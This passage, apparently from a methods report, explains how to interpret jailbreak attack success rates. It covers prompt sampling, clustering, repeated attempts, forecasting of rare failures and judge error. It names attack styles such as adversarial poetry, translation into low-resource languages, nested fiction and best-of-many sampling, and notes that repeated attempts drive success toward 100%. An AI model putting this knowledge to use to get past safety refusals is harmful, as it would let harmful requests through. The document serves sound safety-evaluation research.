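The calculation applies only to HarmBench, because it relies on every behaviour on the list having the same chance of selection, and requests outside the list had no chance. Even if R1 always refused a large class of harmful requests that HarmBench doesn't include, the test would still have produced 50 successes in 50. The result therefore can't be evidence about whether such a class exists, and testing all 400 HarmBench behaviours wouldn't have provided any.

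### From 20 curated poems to 1,200 requests

The poetry study is one of the few that show how misleading a hand-picked prompt set can be. Bisconti and colleagues tested the same 25 models on the 20 curated poems and on the 1,200 MLCommons prompts in machine-written verse. The attack success rate fell from 100% on the curated poems to 66.7% on the larger set for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 50% to 8.9% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

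| Model | 20 curated poems | Exact 95% interval | 1,200 machine-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 83.2% to 100% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 45.7% to 88.1% | 69.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50% | 27.2% to 72.8% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 23.1% to 68.5% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 0% to 16.8% | 1.5% |

The rate was lower on the larger set for every model except GPT-5 nano. For 11 of the 25 models, the rate on the larger set lies outside the exact 95% interval from the 20 poems, although such an interval should miss only about one time in 20. The 11 misses are not independent, because all the models received the same poems and an unusually effective batch would have raised every rate together. But chance is a poor explanation even when the models are considered one at a time. If the poems were a random sample of requests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro complies 66.7%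 of the time, 20 successes in 20 would occur about once in 3,300 samples. For gpt-oss-120b, ten or more successes would occur less than once in 300,000 samples.

The two sets must therefore represent different populations. People wrote the 20 curated poems in English and Italian, while DeepSeek R1 wrote the other 1,200 in English, following one fixed prompt. Their subjects also differ. The MLCommons prompts are spread evenly over 12 hazard categories, including defamation and sexual content, and the curated poems don't cover most of these categories.

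Differences in subject do not seem to explain the whole gap between the two sets, though. Averaged over the models, the success rates for machine-written verse run from 36.5% for sexual content to 52.8% for privacy, so no reweighting of the 12 categories could raise their average to the curated poems' 62%. On weapons of mass destruction, the closest match between the two sets, the curated poems average 53% and the machine-written ones 45%.

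Bisconti and colleagues describe the poems as "manually curated", and the caption of their results table calls them the "Top 20". They do not state how many poems they wrote or how they chose among them. They say they did not adapt the poems to particular models, but this does not rule out a preference for poems that had worked.

Such a preference could have a large effect. Suppose someone writes 40 poems with an average success rate of 43% and a standard deviation of 17 points between poems, which is about the spread among the published 20. The 20 most successful poems would average about 56%. There is no evidence that the authors selected poems this way, but a reader can't rule it out without knowing the selection rule.

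The authors added the 1,200 prompts partly to avoid selection bias, and this works for their main hypothesis. The same requests had an average success rate of 8% in prose and 43% in verse, so verse has an advantage even without the 20 curated poems, although the specific rates of 62% and 100% depend on those poems. The larger set is not fully independent of the smaller one, because five of the curated poems served as style examples for the model that generated its verse. The authors also acknowledge that other ways of generating poems may give different rates, so 66.7% is no more Gemini 2.5 Pro's true rate for poetry than its rate on the curated poems is.

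Curation can be justified if the tester wants to measure what a skilled attacker can do. Attackers also choose their prompts, and they would use the best poems they had. A curated set can then be a fair test, and the average over a large mechanical set would understate the danger. But that is a different estimand, and the tester should describe how the attacker searches for and chooses prompts so that readers can tell how strong an attacker the 20 poems represent.

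### Why 500 responses count as about 167

The 62% average is based on 500 responses, 25 for each poem. The responses are not independent, because some poems work much better than others. The success rates by poem range from 24%, for one on psychological abuse, to 84%, for two on breaking into computer systems. The usual formula gives the average a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, but that formula assumes 500 independent results.

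Some of this spread is chance. If all 20 poems were equally effective, their rates over these 25 models would still have a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, but the actual figure is 16.8. Dividing 16.8 by the square root of the number of poems gives a standard error of 3.8 points for the average. The 95% interval is therefore 54% to 70%, rather than 58% to 66%.

Statisticians call this dependence *clustering*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a *clustered standard error* whenever questions come in related groups. It starts from the square of the ordinary standard error and adds a correction for every pair of results in the same cluster:

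SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here n is the total number of results, s̄ is their average, and the sum runs over ordered pairs of different results i and j that share a cluster. If the results in a cluster are unrelated, the products tend to cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If they always agree, each cluster counts as a single observation.

A shortcut that gives practically the same answer is to add up the deviations from the average within each cluster, square each total, sum the squares, take the square root, and divide by n. At an average of 62%, a poem should get 15.5 unsafe responses from 25 models. The most effective poems got 21, or 5.5 more, and the least effective got 6, or 9.5 fewer. The squares for all 20 poems add up to 335, and √335/500 is 3.7 points. The simpler calculation gave 3.8 because it divides by 19, while this formula in effect divides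 by 20.

The *design effect* expresses the same loss as a ratio of variances. For the poems it is (3.8/2.2)², or about 3, so the 500 responses are as informative about the average as 167 independent ones. For clusters of equal size m, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, measures how strongly results in the same cluster resemble each other. With m = 25 and a design effect of 3, ρ is only about 0.08. A weak correlation is costly here because each poem appears 25 times.

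The correction can be larger for ordinary benchmarks. Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test is about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which puts 250 mathematics problems into several languages, the ratio was 1.88. A prompt set that contains the same harmful request in several translations or paraphrases is clustered in the same way.

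None of this rescues a boundary result. All 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses were unsafe, so every deviation from the average is zero and the clustered standard error is zero too. Each poem also appears only once in a single model's results, so any clustering there would come from something broader than the poem, such as its subject. The six poems on cyber offence average 78% across models and the three on manipulation 44%, which suggests that poems on one subject may tend to succeed or fail together. (It does not show that models are weaker on cyber offence. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that nobody has calibrated the difficulty of prompts across risk areas, so one subject may simply have had easier tests.)

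### Are the test items a sample at all?

Psychologists have argued about this problem since the 1960s. A typical experiment might ask 50 people to read 20 nouns and 20 verbs and find that they read the nouns faster. If the analysis treats only the people as a sample, a significant result means that other people would probably also read these nouns faster than these verbs. It does not show that nouns in general are easier than verbs, because the chosen nouns may happen to be easy ones. Recruiting more people makes this false conclusion more likely, because the test becomes more sensitive to accidental differences between the 40 words.

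E. B. Coleman raised the point in 1964, and Herb Clark made it famous in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", according to the blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Clark's remedy was to treat the words as a sample too. He wrote that "almost everyone" committed the fallacy, in a passage quoted in the Dutch journal volume *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing. Jaargang 27*. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that most researchers would distrust a brain-imaging study that compared five highly variable people with five others, yet many routinely use similarly few stimuli.

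In the poetry study, the poems correspond to the words and the models to the readers. With 100 models instead of 25, the standard error from the formula for independent results would have halved to 1.1 points, but the study would still have had only 20 poems. Clark's argument also applies to the models. Generalising to other models of the same kind requires accounting for the variation between models, which alone gives the 62% a standard error of about 6.2 points.

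The usual reply is that some claims don't need this generalisation. The blog post on Clark's fallacy says that treating stimuli as fixed is not always an error, and *Statistical models*, an online guide to data analysis, describes many modelling choices as decisions between broad and narrow inference. A narrow claim about a fixed benchmark is legitimate. A company that wants to know whether its new model beats the old one on HarmBench can test both on all 400 behaviours and ignore other requests.

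That reply holds for the claim "R1 failed on HarmBench" but not for "R1 lacks robust guardrails", which is about requests outside the list. Treating the items as random doesn't fully solve the problem. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, describes stimuli as "only a random sample" of those the researchers could have presented. Miller likewise asks the reader to suppose that benchmark questions come from a hypothetical, infinite population. For the 20 poems, that population could only be the poems that the same people would have written and selected in the same way. The interval of 54% to 70% applies to those hypothetical poems. The machine-written poems, which are outside that population, had an average of 43%.

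### Planning by the number of sources

A tester who can't sample all harmful requests can still spread a fixed number of prompts over more independent sources. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of doing this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each grade-school mathematics problem from a template. A small mathematics model answered 100 problems at a time, drawn from between 10 and 100 templates. Qiu repeated each design 1,000 times and recorded how much the score varied and how often an ordinary 95% interval contained the score for the full pool.

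| Templates × variants of each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

All four designs use 100 problems, and the ordinary interval is about equally wide in each, but with ten templates it misses the true value half the time. The intraclass correlation was 0.74, so a model that could solve one variant of a problem could usually solve the others, and more variants added little information.

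The purpose of the study was to see whether a tester could predict this loss. From a pilot on 15 other questions, Qiu predicted that scores from 10 templates would vary 3.49 times as much as scores from 100. The measured ratio was 3.52. The textbook design effect gives only 2.77 because it doesn't account for the size of the pool. Drawing 100 templates without replacement from a pool of about 200 gives an unusually stable score, for the same reason that Cisco's 50 of 400 give a slightly tighter bound than 50 from an infinite pool.

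Clusters can be looser than this. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the intraclass correlation was about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

An outside estimate of ρ is especially useful for a result of 0% or 100%, because such a result has no variation from which to estimate ρ. Suppose that no attack succeeds on 50 harmful requests, five built from each of 10 templates. If the requests are independent, the one-sided upper bound on the success rate is 5.8%. With ρ = 0.04, the design effect is 1.16, the 50 requests count as about 43, and the bound rises to 6.7%. With ρ = 0.74, they count as fewer than 13, and the bound is about 21%. If the variants of a template always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only ten observations, and the bound is 26%.

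These figures are rough because the exact formula no longer guarantees its coverage when the sample size is an estimate. Qiu's correlations also come from mathematics and programming, and refusals may not cluster to the same degree. A pilot on other harmful requests, or published results for other models on the same prompts, would be a better source of correlations.

Widening the intervals by the square root of the textbook design effect restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic when the score was the average success rate of single attempts. But when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage after the same correction was only 76% with ten templates. This limit matters for jailbreaks because many attack success rates, including Cisco's, use a similar rule.

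Qiu also found that the design-effect formula fits just as well when the clusters are merely subjects and difficulty levels whose mix changes between tests. Fixing the mix removed that source of variation. A safety tester should therefore decide in advance how many requests to take from each kind of harm. Differences between kinds of harm then no longer add to the uncertainty, although the result applies only to that mix.

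### Whether the requests are harmful

Even a large random sample can represent only the prompt set it was drawn from. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that the common sets represent real use poorly. Most have only 100 to 500 prompts, usually short, in English and repetitive in structure. Some include requests that are not clearly harmful, such as questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places. Researchers often test just 40 or 50 of the prompts and in many cases explain their selection poorly or not at all.

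The paper gives an interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for 75 successes in 150 prompts, but warns that the real uncertainty is probably much greater because new real-world prompts need not resemble the benchmark. It recommends running the full set where possible and otherwise a fixed subset that everyone uses. A shared subset would make results easier to compare, but its prompts would be no more like real requests. Larger tests are limited mainly by the computation they require. One popular attack needs 256,000 forward passes through the model per prompt at its default settings, so researchers often subsample because they lack compute rather than because they are careless.

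A prompt set may also include prompts that would not be harmful to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 kinds of use that AI companies prohibit. Without any jailbreak, success rates on the tested models were 31% to 52%, and 80% to 94% in certain categories. The models may have been very unsafe, or many of the prompts may have been innocent. For example, one prompt in the adult content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps.

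The reviewers read the ten prompts on political activities most closely, comparing them with the OpenAI usage policy that was probably in force at the time. The policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. The reviewers judged that answering one of the ten prompts would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly not violations. Many of the prompts are questions about whether the model can do something, such as write campaign emails, and don't include the details needed to do it. In several cases, the model Llama 3 responded only with a request for more information or generic advice.

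Chu and colleagues reported an attack success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce an explicit prohibition. But a model could refuse the one clear violation, as Llama 3 did, answer the other nine prompts, and still have an attack success rate of 90%.

The audit covers only one category in depth, and its seven borderline verdicts depend on how one reads phrases such as "can you". A strict reader might count eight of the ten as violations. With only 20 or 50 prompts, a tester can check every one against the written policy before the test begins.

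## How the number of attempts produces extreme rates

Changing the number of times a tester tries each harmful request can move an attack success rate from near 0% to near 100%, even when the model, the requests and the judge stay the same.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose a single attempt at a given request succeeds with probability p. The *single-attempt rate* of an attack is the average of p over the requests. The *K-attempt rate* is the share of requests on which at least one of K attempts succeeds.

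Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt at a request independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. A tester who made 392 attempts at each of 50 such requests, and counted a request as successful if any attempt worked, would report an ASR of exactly 100% about 37% of the time, even though 99% of attempts fail on average.

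A rate of 100% is therefore much stronger evidence of weakness when it comes from single attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded unsafely to all 20 poems on the first try. In a random sample of 20 requests, that result would put the single-attempt rate above 86.1% with one-sided 95% confidence. Cisco's 50 successes don't give a similar lower bound for R1's single-attempt rate, because the algorithm could try several prompts for each behaviour. The formula doesn't describe such a search exactly, since an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed sooner than one who makes independent attempts.

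### Why the average is not enough

Requests differ in difficulty, and the K-attempt rate depends on how p varies among them. All four populations in this table have a single-attempt rate of 1%.

| How p varies across requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 2% for half of them, 0% for the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 50.0% |
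| 10% for one in ten, 0% for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| 100% for one in 100, 0% for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Repeated attempts help an attacker most on requests with a small but nonzero chance of success, and not at all on requests that always or never succeed. For a given single-attempt rate, the K-attempt rate is therefore highest when all requests are equally hard and lowest when each request either always succeeds or always fails. For example, GPT-5 nano's rate of 1.47% on the machine-written poems is compatible with a rate anywhere from 1.47% to 77% after 100 independent attempts at each poem.

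### The best of 392 responses against a single one

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their new jailbreak method and 31% for an established competitor, both on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Huang's team tested the new method by collecting 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising response for the judge to assess. For the competitor, the judge assessed a single response.

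If all requests were equally hard, a method could reach an 89% success rate after 392 responses even if each attempt succeeded only 0.56% of the time. The comparison therefore can't show which method is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also counts the best of 392 for the competitor, using the 500 candidate prompts it generates for each request during its search.

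They also tested how often repeated requests succeed without a jailbreak. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat (13B according to an appendix) the 160 unmodified requests from the comparison by Chu and colleagues, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In the original comparison, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on Llama 2 with about 50 attempts per request, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The baseline in that comparison used only one attempt per plain request.

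The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. Many of the 160 requests were also not clearly harmful, and a judge that sometimes flags harmless answers could do so on any of the 50 attempts. The Llama 2 models date from 2023, so these percentages don't show how current models would perform. The arithmetic of repeated attempts still applies to any model that samples its answers. A new jailbreak scored on the best of K attempts needs to be compared with K attempts at the plain request.

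### What temperature 0 hides

At temperature 0, a fixed prompt gets nearly the same answer each time, so p is close to either 0 or 1 and further attempts change nothing, as in the last row of the table above. A model that would comply 30% of the time at its usual temperature may refuse every time at temperature 0, and ten of these identical refusals amount to one observation.

Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests at 51 sampling settings. The single-attempt rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the 49-attempt rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, p fell for many requests, but for more of them it rose from practically zero to a small positive value, high enough that at least one of 49 attempts could succeed.

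Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers, either. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked two models each of 20 harmless questions ten times at temperature 0 through a commercial interface. The answers matched exactly in 98.5% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These accidental differences are a poor substitute for sampling at the temperature people actually use.

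Cisco ran its test at temperature 0, so any variation between attempts at the same behaviour came almost entirely from the algorithm's changes to the prompt.

### Trying many variants of one attack

An attacker can also change the attack between attempts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* tested 36 variants of an attack that disguises requests in a code, with one response per variant for each of 100 HarmBench behaviours. For comparison, the last column below gives the calculated success rate for 36 independent attempts if each succeeded at the mean rate and all requests were equally hard.

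| Model | Mean of 36 variants | Best variant | At least one variant | 36 independent attempts at the mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 81% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 52% | 85% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 17% | 43% | 63% |

For Mistral-7B, the attack success rate is 16% with a typical variant, 81% for an attacker who already knows the best variant, and 100% for an attacker who tries them all. The researchers recommend publishing all three figures with a list of the variants, which they call distributional reporting. They accept that the best variant's rate is a real measure of threat. But on its own, it overstates the typical variant's rate fivefold and leaves out 19 requests for which other variants succeeded.

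The researchers attribute the gap between the best variant and all variants together to the variants succeeding on different requests. Some of that gap must come from having 36 attempts instead of one. In their other experiment, three versions of an automated attack succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of the requests, and at least one version succeeded on 48%. If the attempts were independent and the requests equally hard, those three rates would give a combined rate of 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76, or 49%. To show that variety helps, the researchers would need to compare the 36 variants with 36 repeats of the best one.

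A tester can also require all k trials to succeed, which pushes rates towards 0% as k grows. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, all k succeed with probability p^k, so a success rate of 80% falls to 11% when k is 10. Monteuuis and colleagues applied this kind of rule to four attacks on five open-weight models, counting a jailbreak only if the judge returned "harmful" every time. Requiring ten "harmful" verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge.

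Setting the judge's temperature to 0 eliminated the drop, so the drop came from randomness in the judge. With ten verdicts, one attack scored 86% at a judge temperature of 0 and 32% at a temperature of 1. The precision of these figures is unclear because the paper gives the number of prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another.

### What 0% after one attempt leaves open

A score of 0 of 20 with one attempt per request is weak evidence that a model can withstand a persistent attacker. Suppose every attempt at every request has an independent 3.4% chance of success. The model would then score 0 of 20 half the time. But 100 attempts at a single request are equivalent to five such tests, and the probability that all 100 fail is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. An attacker with 100 attempts per request would therefore succeed on about 97% of requests. A model for which every attempt fails would also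 score 0 of 20, so testing each request once can't distinguish the two models.

With many attempts per request, a tester can estimate how p varies across requests and extrapolate. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* why the average over many requests can shrink much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts. Attacks on easy requests succeed early, which leaves the requests with a tiny p. Most models followed this pattern in jailbreaking data on 159 HarmBench prompts. Llama 3 8B did not, because every prompt succeeded within the attempts allowed, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the decline.

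In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000. They fitted a beta distribution to the values of p, the probability that a single attempt breaks a given request. The share of unbroken requests falls in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of attempts and α comes from the fit. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast share still unbroken after 1,000 is 40% × 10^(−0.4), or 16%.

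Across three attacks, two models and two judges, the forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler forecast, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true p, missed by 12.04 points. It assigns a p of 0 to any request with no success in 100 attempts, which is the same mistake as the zero-width interval. A request with a p of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no success in 100 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

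Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a trained attack generator on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the generator on 75%, according to one of the judges.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a case in which a forecast based on the beta distribution failed because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others rarely or never did. The forecast could not reproduce the rate already observed at 100 attempts, so the paper draws no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts.

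In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) tried each of 400 requests up to 10,000 times on two small models and found that the curve does not follow a fixed power. His five-parameter model predicted the share of unbroken requests to within a factor of about 1.2 on average, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta forecast. But he fitted his model to 30,000 responses per request (300 for each of 100 altered versions), more than the 10,000 he was predicting.

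Biroli's results suggest caution about 100% scores on small prompt sets. Once the attack has had enough attempts to break the hardest request in the set, the measured rate rises rapidly to 100%. A larger set usually contains harder requests, so the rise comes later. Biroli attributes the rapid rise to the size of the prompt set rather than to the model. A score of 100% on 20 requests after thousands of attempts may therefore mean only that none of the 20 was very resistant.

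### Forecasting rare behaviours at deployment scale

Some failures are too rare to appear even once in a test of practical size, but can still occur when a widely used model answers billions of queries a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts such failures from the *elicitation probability* of each query, which is this section's p applied to any unwanted behaviour. A test may produce no bad response and still include queries with a p of 0.1%, so estimating p for each query gives information that a list of passes does not.

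The method concentrates on the most dangerous queries:

1. Measure p for each query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is (1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on).
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries has a p of 0.01% and the top 1 in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. On a straight line, it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase, to 5.18 at 1 in 10,000 and 3.89 at 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have a p of about 2%.

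Jones and colleagues tested this on machine-generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are the more harmful error for safety, and these made up 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous, was too low in 72% of cases.

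A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but an estimate within that margin can still distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand. The main experiments used an easy target, the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could compute without sampling. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole responses and searched them for a telltale keyword. Their predictions of whether the highest p would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time in that experiment.

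The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same population as the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model's refusals violate this assumption. Only ten values determine the line, so an unusual test set can change its slope, and the forecasts have no error bars. The researchers checked the forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, which is far smaller than the increase from a thousand to billions.

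Several papers build on this approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines a new way of estimating each query's risk with an extreme-value forecast for unseen queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains a system so that forecasts from a small set of tasks hold on a large one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of resources. Its estimates vary substantially with the population of prompts, which suggests that the assumption about matching queries is important.

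Neither Cisco's results nor the poetry study's could be used for such a forecast, because they record only whether an attack succeeded on each request, not how probable success was.

### Dividing a budget between requests and repeats

A tester who can afford 500 responses could try 500 requests once or 20 requests 25 times. To compare such plans for estimating the single-attempt rate, let B be the variance of p between requests. Let W be the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single outcome within a request. The observed rate for one request, averaged over K attempts, then has variance B + W/K. Averaging over n randomly drawn requests divides this by n:

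variance of the estimated rate = B/n + W/(nK).

More attempts shrink only the second term. The ratio B/(B + W) is the intraclass correlation from the previous section, with each request as a cluster. Suppose p is 10% for half of all requests and 50% for the other half. Then B is 0.04, W is 0.17, and the single-attempt rate is 30%.

| Requests × attempts | Responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
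| 500 × 1 | 500 | 2.0 points |
| 50 × 10 | 500 | 3.4 points |
| 20 × 25 | 500 | 4.8 points |
| 20 × unlimited | unlimited | 4.5 points |

In this example, 105 requests with one attempt each give the same precision as 20 requests with unlimited attempts.

Repeated attempts can add even less information after a score of 0%. Suppose a tester makes 50 attempts at each of 20 requests and all 1,000 fail. The rule of three with n = 1,000 gives an upper bound of 0.3%, which is valid for the average p of those 20 requests but not for the population they came from. If 13% of requests succeeded on every attempt and the rest never did, a random sample of 20 would miss all the vulnerable ones about 6% of the time, and no number of repeats would reveal them. Without an assumption about how p varies, the upper bound on the population's single-attempt rate is still 13.9%, the same as after one attempt each.

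Measuring what a persistent attacker could achieve requires repeated attempts at each request. Each request still contributes one outcome to the K-attempt rate, so n in the interval formulas is the number of requests. Cisco's interval uses n = 50, however many prompts the algorithm tried. Forecasts from a fitted curve also lose accuracy with fewer requests, though slowly in tests by Feng and colleagues, where the average error rose from 1.7 points with 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

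A tester who wants both rates can try every available request once and then repeat a random subset many times. The repeats have to include requests that failed on the first attempt, because those determine how fast the rate rises with more attempts.

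## How judge errors distort rates near 0% and 100%

The intervals so far are calculated as if the judge labels every response correctly. A perfectly safe model can score above 0% if the judge mistakes harmless responses for harmful ones, and an unsafe model can score 0% if the judge misses harmful responses.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that it marks as successes. Its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly marks as successes.

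Suppose a model gives 100 responses, of which 20 are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It marks 18 of the 20 harmful responses and 4 of the 80 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 22%. In general,

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to attack success rates with one attempt per request. With many attempts per request, the error rates must be those of the verdict on the whole request, because false positives accumulate over attempts just as real successes do.

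A judge's false positives and false negatives cancel at only one true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false positive rate. Its measured rate is correct on average when the true rate is 75%, too high below that and too low above it. The measured rate averages 30% when the true rate is 0%, and 90% when the true rate is 100%.

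To recover the true rate, subtract the false positive rate from both sides of the formula and divide by what multiplies the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

For the 100 responses above, this gives (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 20%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and papers such as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) now apply it to language model judges. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the correction fails when the sensitivity equals the false positive rate. Such a judge flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, so its labels contain no information about the true rate.

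The correction can also give impossible rates. With the same judge, a measured rate of 0% becomes −0.05/0.85, or −6%, and a measured rate of 100% becomes 112%. The formula describes long-run averages, but a small test can by luck contain fewer false positives than expected. Lee and colleagues replace values outside the possible range with 0% or 100%, so a measured rate of 0% or 100% remains unchanged and only its interval changes.

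An impossible answer may also mean that the assumed error rates are wrong for these responses. If a judge's sensitivity were 90%, it would count all 50 responses as successful attacks only 0.5% of the time, even if the model complied with every request.

### How often judges are wrong

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 responses to HarmBench behaviours. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, and the others were small general-purpose chat models given short instructions. The human majority considered 270 responses (45%) harmful. The false positive rates below follow from the precision and sensitivity that Gao reports.

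| Judge | Sensitivity | False positive rate | ASR on the same 596 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 0.9% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 0.6% | 3% |

The attack success rate for one set of responses therefore ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. These judges may not be typical. Gao did not tune the chat models' instructions, which may partly explain the models' low sensitivity, and the classifier had an advantage because it was tested on validation data from its own benchmark.

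Without human labels, a tester can see that judges disagree, sometimes by more than 90 percentage points, but not which judge is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 requests for each. One attack translated the requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and the answers back into English. A search for refusal phrases counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes (96.0%), a trained classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and a language model with a written scoring rubric counted 4 (2.7%). The attack ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. When the researchers read 50 final answers from the model Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, with neither a refusal nor any harmful help.

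Some of their results are 0% or 100% under one judge but not under another. An attack that wraps the request in a nested science-fiction story had no successes in 150 cases according to the classifier, which would put the true rate below 2.0% with one-sided 95% confidence. The rubric judge counted 56 successes (37.3%). Against Vicuna, persuasive rewording succeeded on all 50 requests according to the rubric judge and on 9 according to the classifier.

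In the experiment with 100 answers to each unchanged request, the ASR was 100% using the search for refusal phrases, 80% using the classifier and 50% using the rubric judge. An informal manual review put the rate at about 42%. That favours the rubric judge, but the researchers had not validated it against independent labels. They also point out that judges may disagree without either being wrong, because they may define success differently. The procedures also differed in how they selected among several answers to one request, so not all of the gap comes from labelling.

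### Two tests of 50 requests

If a model never gives a harmful response and the judge has a false positive rate of 3%, the judge labels all 50 responses correctly with probability 0.97^50, or 22%. The other 78% of the time, it counts at least one success, although there were none. The problem is worse with 1,000 requests, because the measured rate is close to 3% and the usual confidence interval around it excludes the true rate of 0%.

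All of the roughly 18 GPT-5 nano responses marked unsafe on the 1,200 machine-written poems could be false positives if the judges' false positive rate was about 1.5%. However, the judge panel used by Bisconti and colleagues marked only 0.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's responses to the same poems as unsafe. That figure includes any false positives, so the panel's false positive rate on Haiku's responses is probably not much higher. If the rate was similar for GPT-5 nano, false positives would account for about 7 of the 18.

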